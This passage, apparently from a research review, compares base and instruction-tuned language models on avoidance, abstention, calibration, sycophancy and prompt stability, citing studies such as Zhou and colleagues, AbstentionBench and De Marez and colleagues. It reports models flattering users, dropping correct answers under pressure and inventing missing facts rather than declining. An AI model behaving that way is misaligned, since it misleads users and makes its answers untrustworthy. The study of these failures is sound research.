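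The results support much of this objection. If avoidance reflected caution, it should become more common as questions get harder, but in most cases it did not. The few correlations between avoidance and difficulty were weak, and appeared in the last three GPT models, all tuned, and a few LLaMA models. Tuned models also produced less off-topic text and more explicit statements that they could not answer. Zhou and colleagues consider this an improvement, but an inconsistent one that was too small to make up for the overall drop in avoidance.

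The reply to the objection is that a user is better off with a visible failure than a hidden one, whatever its cause. A user who asks for the name of a city and gets a list of unrelated exam questions can see that the model failed. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) says users of recent systems easily catch obvious errors but are fooled by plausible citations and confident wrong answers. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense also cite evidence that people tend to act on a wrong answer that sounds confident and to double-check a right one that sounds hesitant.

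This reply makes a convincing case about harm to users, but it does not show that base models track the truth better. Base models produce off-topic text on easy and hard questions alike, so it is weak evidence of what they know. The protection also depends on the prompt, because a base model given a few solved examples can make errors that look as plausible as a tuned model's. The sample prompts that Zhou and colleagues print contain no solved examples, which probably made the base models avoid more questions than they would have with better prompting.

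### Errors on easy questions and the limits of human checking

Users could work around a model's errors if it failed only on hard questions. The researchers therefore divided each task into 30 levels of difficulty and looked for levels at which a model either never erred or always declined to answer. Accuracy fell as difficulty rose, so people's sense of difficulty helps predict where a model will fail. But almost no level was free of errors, and no LLaMA model reached 60% accuracy on even the easiest questions. The main exception was GPT-4 on science questions, which it answered almost perfectly up to medium difficulty.

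GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5-turbo mainly on questions of medium and high difficulty. Zhou and colleagues found no trend toward a smaller mismatch between what people and models find hard. OpenAI's co-founder Ilya Sutskever had predicted in 2022 that this mismatch might shrink over time, according to AlphaGalileo's press release about the study, *Large artificial intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable*. Zhou and colleagues suggest an explanation they did not test, which is that developers add harder material to the training text and aim for higher benchmark scores, which a model can reach without getting every easy question right.

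The three sample questions about cities have difficulty scores between 92 and 99.9, so even the easier questions in that task may be beyond most people. An error on one of them is less surprising than an error in adding 3,913 and 92, the researchers' example of a simple sum that a capable model can get wrong.

In a separate study, people judged whether a model's output was right, wrong or avoidant, or said they were unsure. According to Engadget's *Advanced AI chatbots are less likely to admit they don't have all the answers*, participants typically accepted between 10 and 40% of the wrong answers as right. They did not reject more answers as the questions got harder, although they could tell which questions were hard. Relying on their checks was reasonably safe only for easy additions and a wider range of anagrams, because anyone can check those quickly. Most participants were not experts,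 and a chemist might do better on chemistry answers, but the result weakens the common assumption that a human reviewer will catch a model's errors.

### Stability across wordings

Tuning had a clearer benefit for prompt stability. Zhou and colleagues measure it by choosing two of the 15 wordings at random and asking how often the result stays the same:

stability = ½ × [P(right again, if right the first time) + P(not right again, if not right the first time)]

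They then rescale the result to run from 0 to 100. Averaging the two probabilities prevents a model from scoring well just because it is accurate. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time, but the questions it gets right change at random with the wording. The two probabilities are then 80% and 20%, which average to 50%, so the rescaled score is 0. Such a model would also score 0 if it were right 20% of the time.

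Tuned models were more stable than base models, both by this measure and by a version that compares wrong answers with all other replies. GPT-3 davinci and the untuned LLaMA models could answer some easy questions only when the wording was carefully chosen. The tuned GPT models depended much less on wording, while the change in LLaMA was smaller. Some instability remained at every level of difficulty, and a few wordings did better on hard questions but worse on easy ones.

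This greater stability across wordings is the strongest evidence in the study that tuning improves truth tracking, since rewording a question doesn't change the facts. But a base model's result may change because one wording looks like the start of an answer and another doesn't, so part of the gain may again come from learning to respond to requests. The measure also compares only categories of reply, so a model that names a different wrong city for each wording counts as perfectly stable.

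### Checks on later models

After the study, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues published examples from four newer models: o1-mini, o1-preview, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B. They found the same three problems in all four. For instance, o1-preview unscrambled "electroluminescence" but turned "myyum" into "mummy" instead of "yummy". On questions from the hardest 1% of a task, the o1 models often reasoned for 50 to 140 seconds and then gave a wrong answer instead of declining.

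These examples, which the researchers call anecdotal, show that such failures still occurred in 2024, but not how often, and they include no base versions for comparison. Developers have since replaced all four models, and later reasoning models may well have improved at long additions and anagrams. The more lasting question is whether training a model to reason makes it better at recognizing when it should not answer.

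### Questions that have no answer

All the questions in the *Nature* study have answers, so a correct answer is always better than avoiding the question. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) covers cases where declining is the right response. Researchers at Meta combined 20 datasets containing more than 35,000 unanswerable questions and tested 20 models. Some questions rest on a false premise, some have no known answer, and others leave out a necessary fact. One user asks how much medicine to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram but does not give the dog's weight. The researchers also made math and science problems unanswerable by deleting everything before the final question.

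The main measure is recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstains. No model did well on every dataset, and size made almost no difference. Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters had similar average recall. More accurate models abstained more often on the incomplete math problems, but less often on questions about events after their training ended.

To measure the effect of reasoning training, Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the instruction-tuned models they were built from. DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B comes from Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, and s1.1 32B comes from Qwen 2.5 32B Instruct. The reasoning models abstained 24% less on average, even on math and science. They often invented the missing information. Sometimes they expressed doubt while reasoning but still gave a definite answer. Letting them reason longer made their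 answers to solvable problems more accurate but generally reduced abstention further.

The benchmark also directly compares a base model, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, with tuned versions of it. These are the Tülu 3 models, whose developers released a version from each stage of training. The tuned versions were more accurate than the base model and abstained more often when they should have, except on questions with missing context. The last stage, reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, reduced abstention, as it did in Shi and colleagues' experiment.

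This result is compatible with the *Nature* study, where tuning reduced avoidance, because the two studies count different things. Zhou and colleagues asked only questions that had answers, and counted any text that was not an answer as avoidance. Kirichenko and colleagues looked for replies that express ignorance or uncertainty, or point out what is wrong with the question. Tuning can therefore reduce accidental avoidance and increase deliberate abstention at the same time.

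The comparison with the base model is uncertain because a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, judged which replies were abstentions. It agreed with human labels 88% of the time, but the researchers measured this on replies from GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, which are easier to classify than a base model's rambling text.

*AbstentionBench* tested models such as GPT-4o, o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, so its scores are weak evidence about the best models of 2026. A follow-up, *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025), explains the failures of reasoning models by reporting that their internal activity differs between solvable and unsolvable problems, but that they often fail to use this information to abstain. If so, the problem is partly in how models are trained to give final answers, and developers may be able to correct it. Kirichenko and colleagues found that a carefully written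 system prompt (instructions placed before the user's question) also increased abstention, though they doubt that it improves the models' reasoning about uncertainty.

### Confidence before and after tuning

A developer can also add abstention from outside the model. *How Can Large Language Models Be More Reliable?* (Moros-Daval, 2025), by one of the researchers behind the *Nature* study, proposes measuring a model's confidence in each answer and replacing the answer with "I don't know" when confidence is below a threshold, such as 80%. Moros-Daval wants to choose the threshold so that users can rely on the model for all questions up to a certain difficulty. This works only if confidence is higher for right answers than for wrong ones, and tuning can damage that relationship.

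OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 showed that the model's probabilities for its answers matched its accuracy less well after post-training than before. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense describe that report as an exception, because OpenAI did not continue reporting this comparison in later releases. For current models, the evidence comes mainly from outside researchers, who need open weights to compare base and tuned versions.

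*Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (Müller, Popovič and colleagues, 2026) extended OpenAI's analysis to base, instruction-tuned and reasoning models from several developers. The models answered multiple-choice questions with a single letter, and the researchers used the probability of that letter as the model's confidence. Every prompt contained three solved examples. For each model, the researchers chose the prompt format that put the most probability on the answer letters, which reduces base models' disadvantage.

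Calibration was worse after instruction tuning in most model families, though Mistral's models were an exception. Many tuned models gave almost all the probability to one answer letter on nearly every question. Müller and colleagues call this polarization and distinguish it from ordinary overconfidence. An overconfident model may still be more confident when it is right, which lets a developer correct its probabilities. That correction can't help a fully polarized model, because it is equally confident in every answer it gives, right or wrong.

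Polarization also makes expected calibration error hard to interpret. If a model always reports nearly 100% confidence, its calibration error is about the same as its error rate, so it would be about 10% on a test where the model gets 90% right and 50% on a test where it gets half right. The researchers found larger calibration errors on difficult reasoning questions than on factual ones, but part of that difference may be only because the models got more of the difficult questions wrong.

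Polarized scores can still contain information, so the claim that they contain none is somewhat too strong. Two answers with confidence of 99% and 99.99% fall into the same group on a calibration plot, but the difference could still help rank them. Müller and colleagues calculated ROC AUC, which measures such ranking, but did not use it to judge the methods. Terven and colleagues' tuned Qwen3 model gave true/false probabilities that still ranked its trivia answers fairly well, so scores can remain useful for ranking after tuning in at least some cases.

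The effect of reasoning training on confidence differed by developer. OpenAI's gpt-oss and Mistral's Magistral tended to settle on one option early in their reasoning, and their probabilities were polarized. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 compared several options first and were calibrated about as well as the base models, or better. Müller and colleagues suspect that the developers' training methods explain the difference, but the developers do not disclose enough about them to test this.

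In a second experiment, the researchers asked tuned and reasoning models for long answers, which averaged from 286 tokens on simple word problems to 2,403 on graduate-level science. They compared four ways to measure confidence:

- the model states how likely its answer is to be right;
- the model labels its own answer true or false, and the probability of "true" is the confidence;
- a formula combines the uncertainty of all the tokens in the answer;
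- the model answers ten times, and the confidence is the share of replies that agree.

Only agreement between replies gave well-calibrated results. Stated confidence was almost always high, whether or not the answer was right, although gpt-oss did somewhat better on difficult questions. The true/false probabilities were polarized, like the letter probabilities in the first experiment. The formula multiplied so many token probabilities that the result was close to zero for any long answer.

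Tuned models can therefore still provide a useful signal of uncertainty, but a user who reads only one reply does not see it. Agreement between replies is misleading when a model repeats the same mistake in every one. The researchers saw no sign that this was common on their science and math questions, but they did not test questions built around popular misconceptions. They also left out base models, which followed the long instructions too poorly, so the experiment cannot show whether tuning strengthened or weakened the signal. Nakkiran and colleagues did compare base and tuned models, and which was better calibrated depended on whether the models reasoned step by step.

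## Base and tuned versions compared under pressure to agree

On plain questions, tuned models tried to answer more often than their base versions and depended less on the wording. When the prompt pushes the model towards a false answer, results conflict. In one large experiment, tuned models abandoned correct answers somewhat less often than base models. In another, most base models hardly ever abandoned them, while their tuned versions often did. The two experiments tested several of the same model families, so much of the conflict probably comes from how the researchers questioned the base models and counted their answers.

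### The early disagreement

Perez and colleagues (2022) tested models on opinions rather than facts. They described a user with a particular view, for example on politics or language research, and asked the model for its own view. According to *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026), large base models in that study already agreed with the user, and RLHF neither increased nor removed this agreement. The blogger nostalgebraist (2023) later reran the language research questions on OpenAI's base models and found little or no agreement. Only OpenAI's later instruction-tuned models clearly sided with the user.

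Sharma and colleagues (2023) looked for a cause of sycophancy in human ratings. According to De Marez and colleagues, the study found that matching the user's stated views was among the best predictors of which reply people preferred. Using a model of those preferences to choose replies could also make several forms of sycophancy worse. Preference training can therefore increase agreement, but the finding does not show where the agreement starts, because a reward can only strengthen replies that the starting model already gives.

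In *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026), Yang, Zehr and colleagues repeated the opinion test on three recent models whose developers had released a version from each training stage: SmolLM3 3B, OLMo 3 7B and Tülu 3 8B. Each question offered two stances, so a model that ignored the user should agree about half the time if the users' views are evenly divided. The base models already agreed with the user in 71 to 72% of the replies that took a clear stance, and tuning raised this to 92 to 94% in the final versions.

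Preference training was not the main source of the increase. In SmolLM3, the whole increase came with SFT. In OLMo 3, the largest rise, from 82 to 94%, came in the last stage, reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. Yang and colleagues looked at three tests: this one, one on factual questions and one on personal advice. Across them, preference training raised sycophancy in four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

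A model that echoes an opinion need not be wrong about any fact, however, and the factual tests turned out differently.

### How a margin and a push produce a flip

De Marez and colleagues offered models one true and one false answer to each question. They measured how strongly a model prefers the truth with the truth margin:

S = log P(true) − log P(false)

The logarithm is the natural one, so a margin of 1.0 means that the model gives the true answer about 2.7 times the probability of the false one. The push is the part of the margin that a suggestion takes away:

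push = S without the suggestion − S with the suggestion

A flip occurs when the margin starts above zero and ends below it. The push therefore has to be larger than the margin. Here is an invented example with two models:

| Model | Margin before | Push | Margin after | Probability of the true answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 73% → 38% | Flips |
| B | 4.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 98% → 73% | Holds |

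The suggestion moved model B twice as far as model A, but only A changed its answer, so B would rank as more robust by flip rate. If a developer made B less confident without changing how it responds to suggestions, B would start changing its answers too.

Raw margins also depend on how extreme a model's probabilities are. Suppose training multiplies every difference in log-probability by four. Model A's margin becomes 4.0 and its push becomes 6.0, so the model still flips, even though its margin is now as large as model B's. To allow for this, De Marez and colleagues also divided each model's pushes and margins by the spread of its margins.

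### A modest benefit from tuning, mainly in larger models

De Marez and colleagues tested 56 versions of open models with 0.3 to 32 billion parameters. They kept a question only if the model preferred the true answer in a plain prompt and produced it in at least one of 20 free replies. The models answered most of the kept questions reliably, with a median of 19 correct replies out of 20.

They then added 13 kinds of social pressure. Eight endorsed the false answer through a user's belief, an outside authority or a bribe, and made the models flip their answers 17 to 55% of the time, depending on the wording. The other five were controls that added social detail, such as the user being a professor, without endorsing an answer. These caused flips less than 1% of the time, so the models were responding to the endorsement and not merely to the extra detail.

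For the main comparison, the researchers paired 23 base models with tuned versions of the same size and used only items on which both preferred the truth. Under pressure, the base models flipped 23.3% of the time and the tuned models 16.3%. Under the kind of pressure that hurt each model most, the tuned version did better in 17 of the 23 pairs.

Five of the six exceptions had 4 billion parameters or fewer, and the sixth was Qwen3-14B. In the smaller half of the pairs, below 7 billion parameters, tuning had no consistent effect. It raised the worst-case flip rate by a median of 42 percentage points in the small pairs it harmed and lowered it by a median of 9 points in those it helped.

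The benefit came from larger margins. Tuning raised the margin by a median of 10.75, which multiplies the odds in favour of the truth by more than 40,000. The push also grew, but by less. Much of this growth reflects the more extreme probabilities of tuned models, whose margins were spread almost four times as widely as base models'. After the researchers adjusted for this spread, tuned models still had clearly larger margins, but the experiment detected no improvement in their resistance to the push. In models with up to 2 billion parameters, tuning seemed to make the adjusted push stronger.

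The benefit of tuning also depended on the type of pressure. Tuning reduced flips by 9.1 percentage points when the user stated a belief and by 6.3 points when the prompt cited an authority, but by only 0.7 points when the prompt offered a bribe. The typical margin rose just as much in the bribery test as in the other two, but only items near the tipping point can change the flip rate. Among those items in the bribery test, tuning prevented 327 flips and caused 301 new ones.

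The 7-point average benefit of tuning comes from 28,704 paired observations but only 87 distinct questions. The benefit stayed between about 5 and 9 points when the researchers accounted for the choice of questions. It was no longer reliable when they accounted for the choice of models, because tuning helped or hurt depending on the model's size. The result therefore supports preferring larger tuned models in this kind of test, but it doesn't show that the next tuned model will beat its base version.

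De Marez and colleagues warn that training against overconfidence, as in *CATTO*, might shrink the margin and so make flips more common, though nobody has tested this. But if tuning also enlarges the margins of false answers, as the overconfidence of many tuned models suggests, it will make those answers harder for a user to correct.

### Seven misleading cues and the opposite result

Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, concluded that tuning largely creates the problem. They tested the base and tuned versions of five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions, using seven kinds of misleading cue:

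- the user suggests a wrong answer;
- the prompt contains an irrelevant argument for it;
- the prompt contains a true but irrelevant fact that points towards it;
- solved examples in the prompt have wrong answers;
- the solved examples link an accidental feature, such as the word "squares", to the wrong answer;
- the solved examples follow a misleading pattern of hindsight;
- a fake earlier reply shows the assistant already choosing the wrong answer.

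The researchers asked each question with and without the cue, told the model to answer with a single letter and no reasoning, and took the most probable letter from A to P as its answer. They counted the answer as flipped if the model chose the right letter without the cue and the cue's wrong letter with it, and as held if it chose the right letter both times.

Four of the base models had only 0.2 to 3.9% as many flips as their tuned versions. But these percentages compare raw counts, and the base models had far fewer correct answers to lose. The appendix lists flips and held answers, so we can compare the models more fairly by calculating flips as a share of flips plus held answers.

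| Model | Flips, base | Flips, tuned | Flip rate, base | Flip rate, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11 | 5,953 | 0.3% | 46.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 62 | 5,222 | 1.6% | 31.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 95 | 5,626 | 6.6% | 49.8% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 280 | 7,146 | 7.6% | 64.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 5,580 | 3,677 | 54.4% | 23.6% |

The gap between base and tuned models is smaller in flip rates than in flip counts, but it is still very wide. Mistral's base model has 1.7% as many flips as its tuned model, and its flip rate is about 13% of the tuned model's. Qwen2.5 is the exception. Its base version flipped more than twice as often as its tuned version. Gupta and colleagues note that Qwen's developers used earlier tuned models to filter its pretraining text and to write some of it, which might explain the difference.

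The researchers also compared the stages of OLMo 2's training. The flip rate rose from 5.3% in the base model to 57.7% after SFT. This was the largest change between any two stages, and in this one model it came before preference training. (The pooled counts give 7.6% for the base model, so the researchers presumably averaged differently here.)

### Looking for the cue inside the model

Gupta and colleagues also looked for traces of the cues in the models' hidden states, the lists of numbers that each layer produces as the model processes a prompt. They averaged the hidden states for prompts on which a tuned model flipped, then subtracted the average for prompts on which it held its answer. The difference gives a direction, and the further a prompt's hidden state lies along it, the more likely the model should be to flip.

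To check this, they built the direction from some datasets and tested it on another. Its average ROC AUC for ranking prompts was between 0.69 and 0.82 for the five tuned models, where 0.5 is chance. When they subtracted the direction from the hidden states, the models returned to the right answer on 7 to 20% of the prompts that had made them flip, compared with under 5% for a random direction. At least 90% of the held answers stayed right. This is good evidence that the direction contributes to flips, though most of the flips remained.

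Most of the base models flipped too rarely for the researchers to build a direction in the same way. Instead, they grouped prompts by whether the tuned model had flipped or held its answer, and tested whether the base model's hidden states differed between the two groups. Any difference could come from question difficulty, so they repeated the test without the cue. In the four base models other than Qwen, the cue improved the ranking by only 0.01 to 0.09.

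Gupta and colleagues compare this with an improvement of 0.20 to 0.31 in tuned models and conclude that tuning amplifies the signal three- to fivefold. However, they measured the base models against prompts without the cue and the tuned models against a random direction, so the two figures have different baselines. The scores for a user's suggested answer are easier to compare, averaging 0.83 in the tuned models, 0.70 in the base models, and 0.54 in the base models without the cue. The base models therefore registered the suggestion quite clearly, but for the other cues they showed little beyond the effect of the question itself.

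Reusing the tuned model's flips also limits the test. A base model might respond strongly to a cue but on different questions from its tuned version, and this method would largely miss that response.

In OLMo 2, the directions after SFT were already very similar to those in the final model, which matches the early jump in flips. The researchers found no single direction for all the cues. A user's suggestion and a fake earlier reply both push the model toward a wrong answer, but they produced different directions in every model family, and in Llama the two were partly opposed. Training that stops a model from copying its user may therefore not stop it from sticking to a mistake it appears to have made.

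### Why the two experiments disagree

The experiments by De Marez and colleagues and by Gupta and colleagues both include Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and OLMo 2, so a difference in models is not enough to explain their conflicting results. The cues do not seem to explain the conflict either. Most of Gupta and colleagues' cues do not involve a person who endorses an answer, but the gap between base and tuned models remains if we count only the prompts in which the user suggests one. With Qwen excluded, the base models flipped on 0.5 to 8.4% of these prompts and the tuned models on 14 to 43%.

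These tuned models' rates are fairly close to what De Marez and colleagues found, at least for Gemma (14%), but the base models' rates are much lower than their average of 23.3%. The difference between the studies therefore probably comes mainly from how each team tested the base models.

De Marez and colleagues gave base models a plain question ending where the answer letter should come, and added chat formatting only for models trained with it. Gupta and colleagues instead gave the base and tuned versions the same prompt, using the tuned model's tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. This keeps the text constant, but a base model may not answer a question in a prompt written for a chatbot.

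The counts suggest that this happened. On MMLU questions with a user's suggestion, tuned Llama had 971 answers that flipped or held, and base Llama had 159. Across all cues, each of the four base models had fewer than a quarter as many such answers as tuned Gemma. A model that gave the same letter to every question would get about a quarter of four-option questions right by luck and would appear to resist every cue.

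Results on the smallest dataset suggest that this problem occurs in practice. On the hindsight questions, the base versions of Llama, Gemma, Mistral and OLMo each had exactly 81 correct answers that counted, and each kept all 81 under pressure. Tuned OLMo had 88, so there were more than 81 usable questions. Four models from different developers are unlikely to get exactly the same number right through knowledge, but their counts would match if each gave the same letter every time.

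Other results support this. Base Llama flipped on only 2 of 777 prompts whose solved examples had wrong answers, although base models usually continue patterns in their prompts. The base models also gave hardly any usable answers to prompts with a misleading argument, which Gupta and colleagues attribute to the lack of a template that a base model can follow. Qwen2.5 was the only base model that often answered correctly, and also the only one that often flipped.

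The number of options and how researchers handle the answer letters also matter. Suppose a base model prefers the true answer to a false one by 1 unit of log-probability, prefers the letter A to any other by 5 units, and moves 2 units towards a user's suggestion. If the true answer has the letter A, the model favours it by 6 units, so the suggestion doesn't change its answer. If the false answer has the letter A, the model favours the false answer by 4 units, and the researchers exclude the question because the model was wrong before the user's suggestion. The model therefore keeps its answer on every question the researchers count.

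De Marez and colleagues avoided this problem by showing the two options in both orders and averaging the margins. In the example, the average margin is (6 − 4) ÷ 2 = 1, which is smaller than the push of 2, so the model flips. The same model would have a flip rate of 0% by one procedure and 100% by the other. With more than two options, a model can also abandon the right answer for a letter that the cue did not suggest. Gupta and colleagues count this as neither a flip nor a held answer.

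The experiment shows that tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters are easy to mislead, with flip rates of 24 to 65%. It gives much weaker evidence that the base models were robust. The jump in OLMo 2's flip rate after SFT has the same weakness as evidence, because SFT also teaches a model to answer chat prompts.

### Claims in the prompt and objections in conversation

Yao and colleagues tested four base models (OLMo 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B), all of which were also in Gupta and colleagues' experiment. Their results show that these models do answer the question when given a suitable prompt. They gave each model a plain prompt with up to four options and rotated the options so that the right answer fell on each letter equally often. At least 98.5% of the time, the models wrote the letter that the researchers had read from their probabilities, except for Mistral and,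 on one dataset, Qwen.

Yao and colleagues placed a claim such as "I think the answer is B" before the question, and varied who made it and how reliable that person was. Every base model deferred to these claims to some extent. The order of influence among sources was the same for base models as for their tuned versions. A professor's claim, for instance, had more effect than one from an unreliable source. Yao and colleagues conclude that models learn this deference in pretraining, and that tuning mainly changes its strength and makes the models' answers firmer.

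Giving more weight to a professor than to an unreliable stranger is in line with Bayes' rule, so a model that does this is not necessarily deferring too much.

After the models had answered, the researchers replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", which gives no reason and suggests no other answer. Base models largely kept their answers. Every tuned model dropped correct answers more often than its base version, even among answers that the two had held equally firmly.

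When the objection named another answer, most of the tuned models gave up firmly held answers almost as readily as weakly held ones. This limits the protection that De Marez and colleagues found. A large margin helps only if the pressure does not grow with it, and in conversation the pressure seems to have grown enough to overturn even firm answers. Yao and colleagues describe this as compliance with the disagreement, since a model that treated the objection as evidence would give up its weakest answers first. Unlike a single sycophancy score, their method separates weighing a claim in the prompt, which base models already do, from backing down when challenged, which tuning appears to teach.

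Yang and colleagues found a different result in conversations. They asked three models math and medical questions. After each correct answer, they used GPT-5.5 to write rebuttals at four levels of strength, from a simple denial to one that cited a source. The table shows how often the models switched from a right answer to a wrong one.

| Model | Base | After SFT | After preference training | Final |
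|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |

In all three families, the base models gave up correct answers more often than the final models. The same base models had agreed less often with users' opinions, so "sycophancy" rose or fell with tuning depending on the test.

In testing facts in conversation, Yao and colleagues used one short objection and multiple-choice letters, while Yang and colleagues used arguments and free-form replies that another language model graded. An argument or a citation gives a base model more false text to continue than a short objection does. A weak model may also solve a math problem once and fail it the next time without any pressure, which would look the same as giving in. Yao and colleagues included a neutral request for a final answer, which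 can reveal such failures.

Yang and colleagues also had to discard incoherent replies, which were particularly common among base models, so the remaining conversations may not be typical. Results from other studies are unsettled too. Yao and colleagues cite Genadi and colleagues (2026), who found that base models with 3 to 4 billion parameters abandoned their answers about half the time after a bare challenge, and Blank and colleagues (2026), who found that the tendency to give in grew mainly during preference training.

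### Longer conversations and two readings of one benchmark

*Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (Hong, Byun and colleagues, 2025) introduced SYCON-Bench, a set of 500 five-turn conversations. In the debate test, the researchers gave the model a position on a public issue and then simply disagreed with it. In the second test, the user's questions assumed a stereotype. In the third, the user asked questions that presupposed something false and then defended the false belief.

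The researchers had to give the base models a few example dialogues to get them to hold a conversation. Even then, the base models tended to repeat themselves from the second turn of a debate, so the researchers compared only how often a model kept its position at the second turn. For false presuppositions, they counted how many of the five turns passed before the model first failed to correct the mistake.

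| Model | Debate position kept, base | Debate position kept, tuned | Turns before accepting a false presupposition, base | Turns before accepting a false presupposition, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 71% | 15% | 1.65 | 1.93 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 100% | 98% | 2.12 | 2.31 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 89% | 100% | 2.15 | 2.35 |
| Llama 8B | 94% | 45% | 1.59 | 1.45 |
| Llama 70B | 100% | 99% | 2.40 | 1.90 |
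| Gemma 2 9B | 92% | 86% | 1.51 | 1.86 |

Hong and colleagues say in their abstract that tuning "amplifies sycophantic behavior". De Marez and colleagues, citing the same benchmark, say it showed no clear effect. The two descriptions rest on different parts of the results. Base models kept their debate position more often than their tuned versions in five of the six pairs, and resisted stereotypes longer in five of the six. On false presuppositions, the only part of the benchmark about facts, the tuned version resisted longer in four pairs and the base version in two, and Hong and colleagues report no clear trend.

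De Marez and colleagues' reading is therefore better for factual sycophancy. The debate results are also weaker than the percentages make them look. The base model has a large advantage only in the two smallest pairs, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, and a model can keep its position just by repeating its last reply. A model can also change its position on a public issue without losing track of any fact.

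A model may also fail the false-presupposition test because it doesn't recognize the mistake, not only because it gives in to pressure. When a model had failed to point out a false belief, Hong and colleagues asked it directly whether the belief was true. The models correctly called the belief false in 51 to 75% of these cases, depending on the model. Much of the failure was therefore not due to ignorance, though a false statement may be easier to judge on its own. GPT-4o graded the conversations and agreed with human graders on 81% of a sample from this test, so small differences between base and tuned models may not be reliable.

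### Recent tests of deployed assistants

Researchers still find these failures in newer assistants, but most of those models have no public base version to compare them with. The results show how tuned systems fail in 2026 but not whether tuning caused the failures.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions*, tested Qwen-Plus, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite on 12,165 yes/no questions drawn from real Chinese searches. The models could also answer "uncertain". When the user stated a false belief, DeepSeek with reasoning switched off changed 12.1% of its correct answers to the user's answer and 18.4% to "uncertain".

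Some of these changes in answers were probably not due to deference. DeepSeek lost about 30% of its correct answers, but no model's overall accuracy fell by more than 5.2 percentage points. Unless DeepSeek was initially right on fewer than about one in six questions, many of its wrong answers must have become right, even though the user was pushing it towards the wrong answer. Random variation between replies or a general shift in the model's tendency to say yes or no could cause such changes.

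Turning reasoning on made all three models less likely to change a correct answer to "uncertain", but more likely to change an uncertain answer to the user's false one. Qwen-Plus did this with 56.1% of its uncertain answers, and Doubao with 39.8%. An instruction to judge the facts independently raised Qwen-Plus's accuracy by up to 7.2 points but did not improve the other two models.

Rates were higher in *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026), a study of models that process images as well as text. The most effective kind of pressure, labeled "Statement", led models to the wrong answer in an average of 57.9% of cases, compared with 45.1% for appeals to authority. Under "Statement" pressure, the share of cases in which a model gave in during its written reasoning ranged from 31.5% for Gemini-3-Flash-Preview to 78.9% for GPT-5.4-Mini. These two assistants differ in both pretraining and tuning, and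 without the base models, nobody outside the companies can tell which accounts for the gap.

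## Rewording experiments: do answers stay stable?

A user who insists on a false answer puts obvious pressure on a model. Researchers can also leave the facts alone and change the prompt in less obvious ways. They have studied four kinds of change:

- layout and paraphrase, such as numbering the options of a question instead of lettering them;
- the form of the question, such as asking whether a claim is true instead of asking for the answer;
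- the phrasing and attribution of a user's claim;
- the system prompt.

A model that tracks the truth should ignore changes in layout and accept a claim only when it is true. The source of a claim can reasonably matter, because experts are right more often than strangers. A system prompt may change the tone or level of detail of a reply, but not which answer is correct.

### Layout and paraphrase

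Early experiments, including well-known work by Sclar and colleagues (2023) and Mizrahi and colleagues (2024), found that small changes to a prompt could greatly alter a model's score. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026), a review of this research, reports that Mizrahi and colleagues' study covered more than 6.5 million test items, 20 models and 39 tasks. The review also cites Cao and colleagues (2024), who found that Llama-2-70B-chat scored 9.4% with the worst prompt and 45 percentage points higher with the best. Its scores varied slightly more between prompts than those of the 7-billion-parameter version, so greater size did not make the model more stable.

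Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of this variation comes from rigid scoring. In many multiple-choice tests, researchers take the answer option with the highest probability as the model's choice instead of reading its reply. This can misrepresent the model's answer if its reply would have begun in some other way. Exact matching of written replies can also miss correct answers, as Terven and colleagues' audit showed.

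To test this, the researchers gave seven tuned models, including Llama 3.1 8B, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, six sets of questions in 12 templates each. They scored the answers with the usual rules where these were available, and again with a language model that compared each reply with the correct answer. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, the rigid method gave Gemma 2 9B an accuracy between 25% and 90%, depending on the template. The standard deviation was 28 percentage points. With the language model as judge, it was half a point. (The paper also gives a range of 17 points for the judged scores, which is impossible with 12 templates and so small a standard deviation.)

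Better scoring also made the ranking of models more stable. The table shows the average rank correlation between templates for the four open models, where 1 means two templates rank the models identically.

| Test | Rigid scoring | Language model as judge |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 |

On GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions, the models' ranking still changed considerably with the template. The correlation rises to 0.90 with all seven models, but the three added models are proprietary. A large gap between their scores and those of the open models would raise the correlation even if the order of the open models kept changing.

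A stable average can also hide changes in individual answers. For each of the six sets, human annotators checked one model's replies to 50 questions. The model was right with all 12 templates or wrong with all 12 on 73% of the questions overall, but on only 52% in GPQA Diamond. Gemma's average accuracy on ARC-Challenge hardly moved, yet it answered 14% of the sampled questions correctly with some templates and incorrectly with others, so gains on some questions must have offset losses on others. One deviating reply out of 12 is enough to break agreement, so any two templates would disagree less often than the full set of 12. Random sampling of tokens does not explain the differences, because the models always wrote the most probable next token.

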